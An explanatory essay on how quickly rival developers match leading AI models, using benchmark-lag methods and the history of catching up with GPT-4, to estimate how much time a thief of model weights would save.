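# How fast rivals catch up with frontier AI models, and what that means for model theft

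## What is the right baseline for judging a stolen model?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so governments and AI developers treat the theft of weights as a serious security problem. But how much a thief would gain depends largely on how soon the thief would have had an equally good model anyway, and rivals usually match a leading model within months of its release without stealing anything.

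### How developers make and share models

Most current AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is the strength of one connection (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Training starts with weights that produce useless output. The model processes an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and reward it for good answers. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

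Running a finished model is called inference. Chips combine a user's question with the stored weights to produce an answer, and the weights don't change. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, although serving millions of customers still takes a great many chips. Weights are worth stealing because a thief can skip the training and needs only enough hardware to run the model.

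Customers use a closed model through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay with the developer. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights, and the developer can never take them back. Open source is a stricter standard than open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Someone who downloads such a model can run and alter it but could not repeat the training, and a thief who takes only the weights is in much the same position.

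The best models at the end of 2026 are closed. Artificial Analysis, a company that gives competing models the same tests, combines the results into a score called the Intelligence Index. Its mid-November ranking, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), has Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, about three months behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo first among the American ones, about six months behind. "Frontier" here means the highest capability of any publicly released model. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which matters a good deal for theft.

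The baseline is better measured in months than in test points, because it should show how long a thief would otherwise have had to wait for a comparable model. A gap in points doesn't measure that wait, and its size depends on the tests used. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader on the new tests, compared with 3 on the old ones.

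### Time saved

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Estimating the value of a theft therefore requires comparing what would happen with the theft to what would happen without it.

Take a capability level C. It might be the overall score of a newly released model, or the ability to do some particular job. Without the theft, the rival would reach C on some date, the counterfactual baseline. With the theft, it has a working copy of a model at level C on some other date. Then:

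*time saved = max(0, date the rival would reach C without the theft − date it can use the stolen model)*

The "max" stops the figure from going negative. If the rival would have reached C before it got the stolen copy running, it can ignore the copy and has lost no time.

An invented example shows how much the date of the theft matters. A developer releases a model on 1 January. A rival, working without stolen material, would match it on 1 July. The rival would need one month to set up a stolen copy.

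| Date of theft | Stolen copy usable | Rival would match the model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October, three months before release | 1 November | 1 July | 8 months |
| 1 January, release day | 1 February | 1 July | 5 months |
| 1 May, four months after release | 1 June | 1 July | 1 month |
| 1 June or later | 1 July or later | 1 July | none |

The time a rival saves by stealing a model depends on three durations. Let L be the lag between the model's release and the rival's own matching model, d the delay between the release and the theft (negative if the theft comes first), and s the set-up time. The time saved is then max(0, L − d − s). When this is above zero, each extra month of delay or set-up reduces it by a month, and each extra month of lag increases it by a month.

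The time needed to set up a stolen model is easy to overlook. Weights are a file that can't do anything on its own, so the thief also needs enough chips to run a large model and software that fits the model's architecture. The thief may have to write some of that software without documentation.

The October row also applies only if the model has already reached level C by then. If the developer is still halfway through training, the thief gets a weaker model, and the calculation has to use that lower level, which the rival would have reached sooner on its own.

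The baseline without the theft still includes whatever the rival can gain from reading published papers, hiring people from the leading lab or studying the released model's answers. It also includes open-weight models, which are all that matters for some thieves. Suppose the thief in the example is a government with no lab capable of training such a model, and an open-weight model at level C comes out on 1 August. The government would need a month to set up either model, so its baseline is 1 September, and stealing the closed model on its release day saves seven months. Because set-up takes the same time either way, the saving equals the lag between the two models' releases.

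Debates about whether to publish weights already use a baseline of this kind. Bengio and colleagues describe "marginal risk" as how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. They also warn that small additions can build up, even if each is tolerable on its own. Repeated thefts can add up in a similar way. A rival that steals one model on release day is ahead of its own schedule until 1 July, when it would have caught up anyway, but a rival that can steal every new model on release day stays ahead of its schedule.

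### A precedent in trade secret law

American lawyers worked out much of this decades ago in the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law for the US states last amended in 1985. In their comments on the Act, the drafters wrote that a court order against using a stolen secret should last only long enough to cancel the thief's "lead time" over honest competitors. In their example, company A has a secret, B misappropriates it, and C later works it out lawfully by taking A's product apart. The order against B should end once B's lead time is gone.

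Two of the court cases they cite correspond to the two dates in the formula. In a dispute between the ski makers K-2 and Head, the longest appropriate ban was the time the defendant would have needed to discover the secrets lawfully, by independent development or reverse engineering, which is the counterfactual baseline. In the other case, the courts denied a preliminary injunction partly because an explosion at a plant had kept the alleged thief from exploiting its head start. A thief who cannot run a stolen model is likewise unable to exploit the head start it offers.

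### Why training cost and development time mislead

Suppose the leading developer in the example spent eighteen months and $300 million on its model. A theft would save the rival only the work it still had to do. On release day the rival was six months from the same level and had already done the rest, so stealing the model then would save it six months and the cost of the remaining work, rather than eighteen months and $300 million.

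For a rival that starts from nothing, the right baseline is also the date by which it would have matched the model without stealing it, rather than a fixed eighteen months. It might need far longer than that if it lacks chips or experienced staff, or less time because it can build on published methods and open-weight models that did not exist when the leader began.

Cost can help measure the money a theft saves, provided it covers only what the rival would still have spent to reach C and now does not spend. A rival can save money without saving time, or the reverse. One that steals the model on 1 June saves no time, because the copy starts working on the day its own model would have been ready. But if it cancels the last month of its own training, it saves that month's bill. Another rival steals the model on release day and continues its whole training programme because it wants to get past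 C. It gains five months' use of a better model but may save almost no money.

The trade secrets law's drafters also dealt with saved development costs separately, as a matter of damages. They point to *Telex v. IBM*, where the court held Telex liable for development costs it had saved on a product, even though the product never went to market and so gained Telex no time there.

### Banerjee's argument and its exception

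Stolen weights may not be worth much if followers are only months behind. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and a former security engineer, makes this point in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post labeled "hastily written". Banerjee considers a thief who hopes to sell a stolen model to other governments, some of which might pay $100 million or more. Banerjee doubts that the weights are worth that much, mainly because a buyer could use an open-weight model for free if such models are "just a couple months behind the frontier".

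Two other considerations lower the price. A thief could hardly make money by offering the model to the public, because it would lack the chips and economies of scale to undercut the original developer. Weights also reveal a model's architecture but little about how it was trained, so the buyer would not learn from them how to build the next one. Banerjee cautions, however, that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might reveal secrets when prompted, and that a thief skilled enough to get the weights has probably taken many of the developer's research secrets as well. With those secrets, the rival may also build its later models sooner.

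This seems right as an argument about price on the open market, as long as open-weight models reach level C on the tasks the buyer cares about, which a close overall score does not guarantee. The argument is weaker for a thief who needs the model only briefly. Banerjee separately lists removing a model's safeguards for purposes such as mass surveillance or weapons development, and a few months' head start could be enough to do serious harm. The formula gives the length of that head start but doesn't account for what the thief does with it.

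Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models, especially those that speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines a GPT-8 that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes AI research five times as fast. A country that stole it could use it for its own research and might overtake the leader. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model may be less worth stealing if it doesn't provide such a speed-up.

That condition is a little too strict. In the invented example, stealing the model three months before release saves the rival eight months, compared with five for stealing it on release day, whether or not the model is any good at research. But a model that is good at research also speeds up the rival's progress beyond C. If the rival spends those eight months working at five times its normal pace, it does forty months of ordinary research, thirty-two more than it otherwise would have. That is an upper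 limit, because experiments need chips as well as ideas, and the rival may be short of chips. Even a much smaller speed-up would bring forward levels of capability above C, and the time saved at C doesn't include those gains. They have to be calculated separately for each higher level, by comparing the date the rival would have reached it unaided with the date it reaches it with the stolen model's help.

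## How is the lag between two AI models measured?

To estimate L, the lag in the formula for time saved, researchers must determine when one model has matched another. They compare the models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as answering graduate-level physics questions or fixing bugs in real software. Converting these scores into a lag in months takes several steps, and different choices in those steps can change the estimate from two months to eight.

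### Timing the first model past a threshold

The simplest method is to measure how long open-weight models take to reach the benchmark scores that closed models have reached. In *How far behind are open models?*, Ihle and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), was released on 12 September 2024 and was the first to pass several thresholds. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 passed some of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, so the lag at those thresholds was 4.3 months. If the same two models determine the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair counts once.

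A single release can produce several lags, because it can match or beat several earlier scores at once. A reader of the post asked about a hypothetical official result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, on the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. That result could match or beat scores that Google and Anthropic models had set five months earlier, as well as others set eight or nine months earlier. Ihle and colleagues gathered about 110 such lags from 17 benchmarks and drew a smoothed curve through them.

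The method needs almost no statistics, and anyone can check a data point by looking up two scores and two dates. But each lag depends on two test results, and it is correct only if the benchmark's operators tested every model that might have reached the relevant score first.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most models have scores on only some benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. If models A and B both have scores on one benchmark, and B and C both have scores on a harder one, A and C can be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

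This approach now produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology*, by the research group that maintains the index, gives the formula:

*expected score = σ(α(C − D))*

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because σ(0) = 0.5, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

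A benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models of similar ability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Two models with abilities four points below and four points above that difficulty should score 42% and 58% on WeirdML, but 30% and 70% on ARC-AGI. The gap between their scores is more than twice as large on ARC-AGI, although the difference in ability is the same.

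The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, since a score near either end mostly shows that the test was too hard or too easy. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's ECI can shift slightly even when nobody has retested it, because every new result goes into a joint fit with all the others.

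Ho and colleagues acknowledge that putting a model's ability into one number is a simplification. They found that several Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Two models with the same index score can therefore be months apart on the ability a thief wants.

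### CAISI's scale

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, works with individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students and exam questions. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the chance that a model solves a task as:

*chance of success = σ(θ − δ)*

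Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The formula has no slope parameter, so every task separates models equally sharply. CAISI gives equal weight to each subject area, and to each benchmark within an area, so that a benchmark with hundreds of tasks doesn't outweigh one with thirty.

The formula becomes easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels δ, so the ratio depends only on the two abilities. CAISI stretches θ onto a scale where, in the words of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), 400 points equate to "a 10x increase in the odds of solving tasks". (The V4 Pro evaluation gives threefold odds per 200 points, which is the same scale rounded.)

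OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The difference is 460 points, so the ratio of their odds is 10^(460/400) = 10^1.15, or about 14. What that means in practice depends on the task:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving the task | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

The two models perform similarly on easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 succeeds far more often on hard ones. CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the ratio is between about 11 and 18.

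### From a score to a date

The usual way to convert a 460-point gap into a lag is to find the date when the frontier was at the follower's current level and count the time since then. Comparing the two models' release dates doesn't work. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before DeepSeek released V4 Pro, but V4 Pro was clearly more than one day behind. The lag measured this way is not an estimate of how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier.

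The table behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models provides a small example. Take only these four:

| Model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag can be correctly measured in two ways. The frontier passed K2.6's level on 18 November, five months before K2.6 was released. GPT-5 reached 150 points in August, and open-weight developers took more than eight months to reach the same level.

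The scores are also uncertain. K2.6's plausible range is 148.4 to 159.3, and Gemini 3 Pro's score falls well within it. Epoch AI therefore refits the index many times on resampled data, and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of those runs. If K2.6 counted as level with Gemini 3 Pro under that rule, its lag would start on 11 December and shrink to a little over four months. Averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch's lag is four months under this rule, and six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

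CAISI identifies the older American model that a Chinese model most resembles. For V4 Pro, this was GPT-5, which is about eight months older. CAISI also fits a straight line to each country's frontier models and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between the two lines.

Another approach is to divide the gap between two models' scores by the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their own scale, and that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other. That puts the tenth model a little over four months behind the first. But the pace changes, and if the frontier starts moving twice as fast, the same gap represents half as many months.

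### Errors, and which way they push

Leaked or targeted benchmarks usually make the lag look too short. Questions from a public benchmark can end up in training data, and developers can also train models on similar ones. Ihle and colleagues found a lag of roughly four to six months across nine public benchmarks and roughly eight to ten months across eight private ones. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) says that leading American labs pay enormous sums for training environments, in which a model practises tasks and gets automatic feedback, and that followers later buy the same environments at a steep discount. If an environment resembles a test in a popular index, a follower can stay close on that test. Lambert nonetheless thinks it would be naive to attribute the Chinese models' results to this alone, and considers the models "genuinely strong".

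Leaks can also favour the leader, which makes the lag look too long. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and has access to most of its problems. The ARC-AGI tests carry a similar risk because testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's service, whereas open-weight models usually run on someone else's machines. Some of the eight-to-ten-month lag on private tests may come from such leaks. I still trust that figure more than the lag on public tests, since these risks affect only four of the eight private benchmarks.

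Self-reported scores can make the measured lag too long or too short. Anthropic reported that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to test settings. Ten percentage points is enough to cross two more thresholds. An inflated score for the leader makes it appear to reach a threshold too early, which lengthens the lag, while an inflated score for the follower shortens it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Ihle and colleagues used self-reported scores for every first crossing by an open-weight model, so that lag is probably too short. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* separates developers' figures from Epoch AI's own test runs and outside leaderboards, so readers can see which scores to doubt.

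Missing models cause errors in both directions too. If nobody tested the closed model that reached a level first, the lag is measured from a later model and comes out too short. If the missing model is open-weight, the lag is measured to a later model and comes out too long. For instance, Epoch's table had no ECI for V4 Pro, which may have lengthened its spring average but can't have shortened it. Ihle and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge which thresholds to discard because an untested model would probably have changed the result. They then overruled it in several cases, always to keep a data point. Their method therefore involves a fair amount of judgement, although it looks mechanical.

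Luck in test scores tends to make the measured lag too long. The first model to pass a threshold often does so with a lucky score, and a group with more models has more chances of getting one. Suppose that several models would each average 58% on a test, with a typical random error of three points. A single model has about a 25% chance of scoring above 60%, but with five models the chance that at least one does is about 77%. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models tend to get a lucky score first.

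Faulty hosting also makes the lag look longer than it is. People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's own service, so they often rent open-weight models from other companies that promise not to keep the data. Those companies sometimes set a model up badly, which lowers its scores a little without anyone noticing. This affects private benchmarks most and may explain some of the difference between the lags measured on private and public ones.

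### DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months behind or eight

DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, models roughly two months old at the time. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On CAISI's scale Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives it about three times V4 Pro's odds on a given task. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
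|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
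| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |

V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 on four of the first six tests and no more than five percentage points behind on the other two. It trails by 14 to 17 points on the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. PortBench is private, and so are most of the ARC-AGI-2 questions, which suggests that leaked questions or training targeted at particular benchmarks explain part of the difference. They can't explain all of it, because V4 Pro also trails on the hacking challenges, which CAISI lists as public.

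Brand and Lambert (2026) object in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that those three tests produce most of the gap, and the table supports this. But the mathematics tests could hardly have shown a gap, because all three models score above 90% on them. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of five percentage points there is one or two questions. Any difference in ability would therefore have to show up on tests where the models' scores are not already close to the maximum. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not select them afterwards to target V4 Pro's weaknesses.

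One of their more specific complaints is that V4 Pro took only part of the hacking test, and CAISI estimated the rest with its statistical model. This is a real weakness, but the 32% result is plausible, since a newer and stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 39% in July. Another is that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard. According to a reader of Ihle and colleagues' post, the official scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were about six percentage points higher than CAISI's, so CAISI's scoring does not seem to have inflated the American models' scores.

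Brand and Lambert's best point is that CAISI ran every model in the same plain software, a simple loop with a fixed budget, while developers train their models to work inside richer tools such as Claude Code. Settings do affect scores, as CAISI found when GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that its developer recommends. But it is unclear whether better tools would help V4 Pro more than its American rivals. Brand believes that open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

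CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it rented and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score, so faulty hosting is unlikely to explain the eight-month lag.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda because it is a government body, and notes that the Artificial Analysis index shows a steady gap while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. The article gives no evidence that the tests are biased. Two months later, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and about equal on hacking tasks to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. An agency determined to show China falling behind would be unlikely to publish those results. The six-month lag is not strictly comparable with CAISI's earlier eight-month figure, because CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a new hacking test between the two evaluations.

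The claim that the gap is widening seems much shakier to me than the eight-month estimate. It depends on the slopes of two lines, each drawn through a small number of record-setting models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses 18,000 simulated test conditions to show that some common ways of fitting item response theory models give unreliable rankings when there are few AI models (CAISI had 35) or their abilities are unevenly spread.

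Other measurements suggest that eight months is reasonable, though towards the high end. It matches the lag that Ihle and colleagues found on private tests. Brand and Lambert cite an ECI gap of three to seven months between open and closed models since R1. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, though an average over that period is a poor guide to the lag in any one spring. The two-month estimate, by contrast, relies on tests that DeepSeek chose.

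### The months before release

All these methods count from public dates, but a developer has a working model before anyone else can use it. OpenAI announced o3, a successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Epoch AI's table lists both dates, and the choice between them changes a rival's lag by almost four months. Leading labs also hold back some of their best work for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so some models are never released.

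Followers also have their models running privately before release. If the releases are L months apart, and the leader had its model running p months before release and the follower q months before, the lag between the two working models is L + p − q months. For example, if the releases are six months apart, and the leader's model ran privately for four months and the follower's for one, the lag between working models is nine months. The two lags are equal only if both sides hold their models back for equally long.

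How much it matters that a follower keeps its model private for months before release depends on who the thief is. A rival lab can use its own model as soon as it works. In the earlier invented example, the rival would match the stolen model on 1 July. If that is the rival's public release date, but its model is running in-house by 1 June, a theft on the day the stolen model was released saves four months instead of five. A government waiting for an open-weight model can't use it until the weights are available, which can be after the launch. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 but promised the weights for 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

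## How long did rivals take to match GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and for most of that year no other developer had a language model close to it. Google was the first to announce a higher score on a major test, nine months after GPT-4's release. The first open-weight model to match GPT-4 on most measures came 16 months after the release.

OpenAI had a working version of GPT-4 well before releasing it. Training finished in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. The company then tested and refined the model, and gave more than 50 outside experts access to early versions. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the release came 218 days after training ended, which puts the end of training on 8 August.

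GPT-4 led its rivals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its score as 86.4%, compared with 70.7% for the best language model from any other developer under similar conditions and 75.2% for the best model tuned specifically for the exam.

### The first models to match it

| Group | Model | Date | Months after GPT-4 | Basis for the match |
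|---|---|---|---|---|
| US closed | Gemini Ultra | December 2023 (announced) | 9 | MMLU |
| US closed | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 12 | WeirdML |
| Chinese | First to pass GPT-4 | May 2024 | 14 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Open-weight | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | Several benchmarks |

Google's match is the most doubtful of the four. *Gemini* (2023) gives Gemini Ultra 90.0% on MMLU, but Google got that score by having the model reason in writing and sampling 32 answers to each question. With the simpler five-example prompt that OpenAI had used, Ultra scored 83.7%, a little below GPT-4. The public couldn't use Ultra until February 2024, so the lag is 11 months if measured from release to release.

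In the meantime, outsiders could test only the smaller Gemini Pro, which performed more like GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5. In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), Pro scored 65% on MMLU, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024) also found that the Gemini model tested was far behind GPT-4 on text and code, although it was better at translation and other multilingual work.

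The evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 is stronger. It was a significant advance over GPT-4 on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. But the result depends on the test. *clembench-2024* (2024) scores models on dialogue games, and a version of GPT-4 was the best closed model there in June 2023, November 2023 and May 2024. So 14 months after GPT-4's release, no rival had overtaken OpenAI's best version on those games.

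A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in May 2024, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 scores about 126, with a plausible range of 119 to 130. That range is so wide that the two months between the Chinese match and the open-weight one don't mean much.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. These are some of the scores from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with OpenAI's original GPT-4 results where they exist:

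| Benchmark | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, January 2024 version | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4 | 85.1 | 87.3 | 89.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67.0 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.0 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 96.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | – | 64.5 | 73.8 | 76.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | – | 41.4 | 51.1 | 53.6 |

In Meta's full comparison of 16 tests, Llama 3.1 405B beat the January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 14 and GPT-4o on nine. These are Meta's own figures, but Epoch AI also concluded in a November 2024 report that the model had matched the original GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that this took about 16 months, TIME reported.

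### Why the same model was also 71 days behind

Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind frontier closed models when it was released. Both this figure and the 16-month figure are right because they measure the lag at different levels of capability.

The 16 months run from GPT-4's release to the first open-weight model at GPT-4's level. Raschka instead takes the Llama model's score, which was higher than GPT-4's, and looks back to the first closed model that reached it. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's tests. Counting back 71 days from 23 July leads to 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. GPT-4o and the Llama model also have the same ECI score, 128, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*.

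The two lags are so far apart because the frontier had hardly risen since GPT-4. OpenAI took 14 months to get from 126 to 128 on the ECI. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI building GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o matches GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code and costs half as much.

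When the frontier is that flat, a small difference in score changes the lag a lot. If the Llama model had scored two points lower, it would have tied with GPT-4, and the lag would have been 16 months instead of 71 days. Two points is well within the uncertainty in GPT-4's score, so the 71-day figure is not robust.

Other tests give a longer lag behind GPT-4o. On a composite of four benchmarks, Cloutier and colleagues score the Llama model at 86 and GPT-4o at 95.5. By their account, open-weight developers matched GPT-4o only in December 2024, seven months after its release, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index built around newer, harder tests, and finds that DeepSeek V3 was level with Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older.

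A government that depended on open-weight models would have waited until July 2024 for one as good as GPT-4. Stealing GPT-4 on its release day in March 2023 would have saved it about 16 months, since either model would have taken about as long to set up. A Chinese developer able to use the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 would have saved 14 months, less the time needed to set up the stolen copy. The 71-day lag would apply if the same government had instead stolen GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

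A thief who took GPT-4 as soon as it finished training would have gained up to seven more months, for a total of about 23 months for the government in this example. The copy would have lacked OpenAI's later refinements and been harder to use as an assistant, but it would still have had most of the knowledge. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after post-training with human feedback.

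### What held followers back

The best-supported explanation for the delay is a shortage of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Falcon-40B, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates released in May 2023, took 2.4 × 10^23, about a ninetieth as many. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, which it describes as almost 50 times the figure for the largest Llama 2 model. The largest model in Llama 2, the leading open-weight family of mid-2023, therefore took roughly one twenty-seventh as many operations as GPT-4. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), by Falcon's developers, estimates that open models were about 18 months behind closed ones in pre-training compute, which is close to the lag in capability that followed.

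Compute can't be the whole explanation. Google had plenty of chips and still needed nine to 11 months to match GPT-4. Training DeepSeek V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth of GPT-4's total, yet by Cloutier and colleagues' measure it matched GPT-4o. By late 2024, a follower with better methods could reach GPT-4's level with much less compute than OpenAI had used.

Data mattered too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of compute. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, and filtered the text more carefully. It credits the improvement mainly to better and more varied data and to the larger scale of training. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both had a 70-billion-parameter model, which allows a rough comparison at the same size. On clembench's dialogue games, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one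 by 55 points in June 2023 and by 25 in May 2024, and the latest gain came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Part of that gain came from following the games' formatting rules more reliably. The rest could be due to better text, more text or the extra compute needed to process it.

The evidence that secrecy caused much of the delay is weaker. OpenAI's technical report withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, which scored the model for openness in May 2024, found no new disclosure about how OpenAI built the dataset. But followers evidently didn't need a secret design, since Meta matched GPT-4 two months later with a standard architecture, little changed from Llama 2, and a fairly simple post-training procedure.

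Rivals had to repeat work that OpenAI had already done. Before committing to a very large training run, a developer needs some confidence that it will succeed. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error on a set of computer code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Meta trained its own series of smaller models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, to choose the size of its largest model and the mix of training data. A published recipe would have saved some of this work, but nobody has measured how many months it would have saved.

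Running so many chips together was another obstacle. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which had to work in step, so one failure could force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days it recorded 466 interruptions, nearly nine a day, of which 419 were unplanned. Meta had automated most of the recovery, so its engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and the chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A team without automated recovery would have lost more time, but Meta's account doesn't include enough information to estimate how much. Meta also chose a standard design over a mixture-of-experts one, which uses only part of the model for each token, because it expected the standard design to train more stably.

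### Was the long lag typical?

That delay was normal for its time. The rush of similar models that Falcon's developers call a "scaling frenzy" began about a year after OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Meta's OPT-175B, an open-weight model trained with slightly more compute than GPT-3, came out almost two years after it, in May 2022. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Epoch AI reported in 2024 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by five to 22 months, depending on the task.

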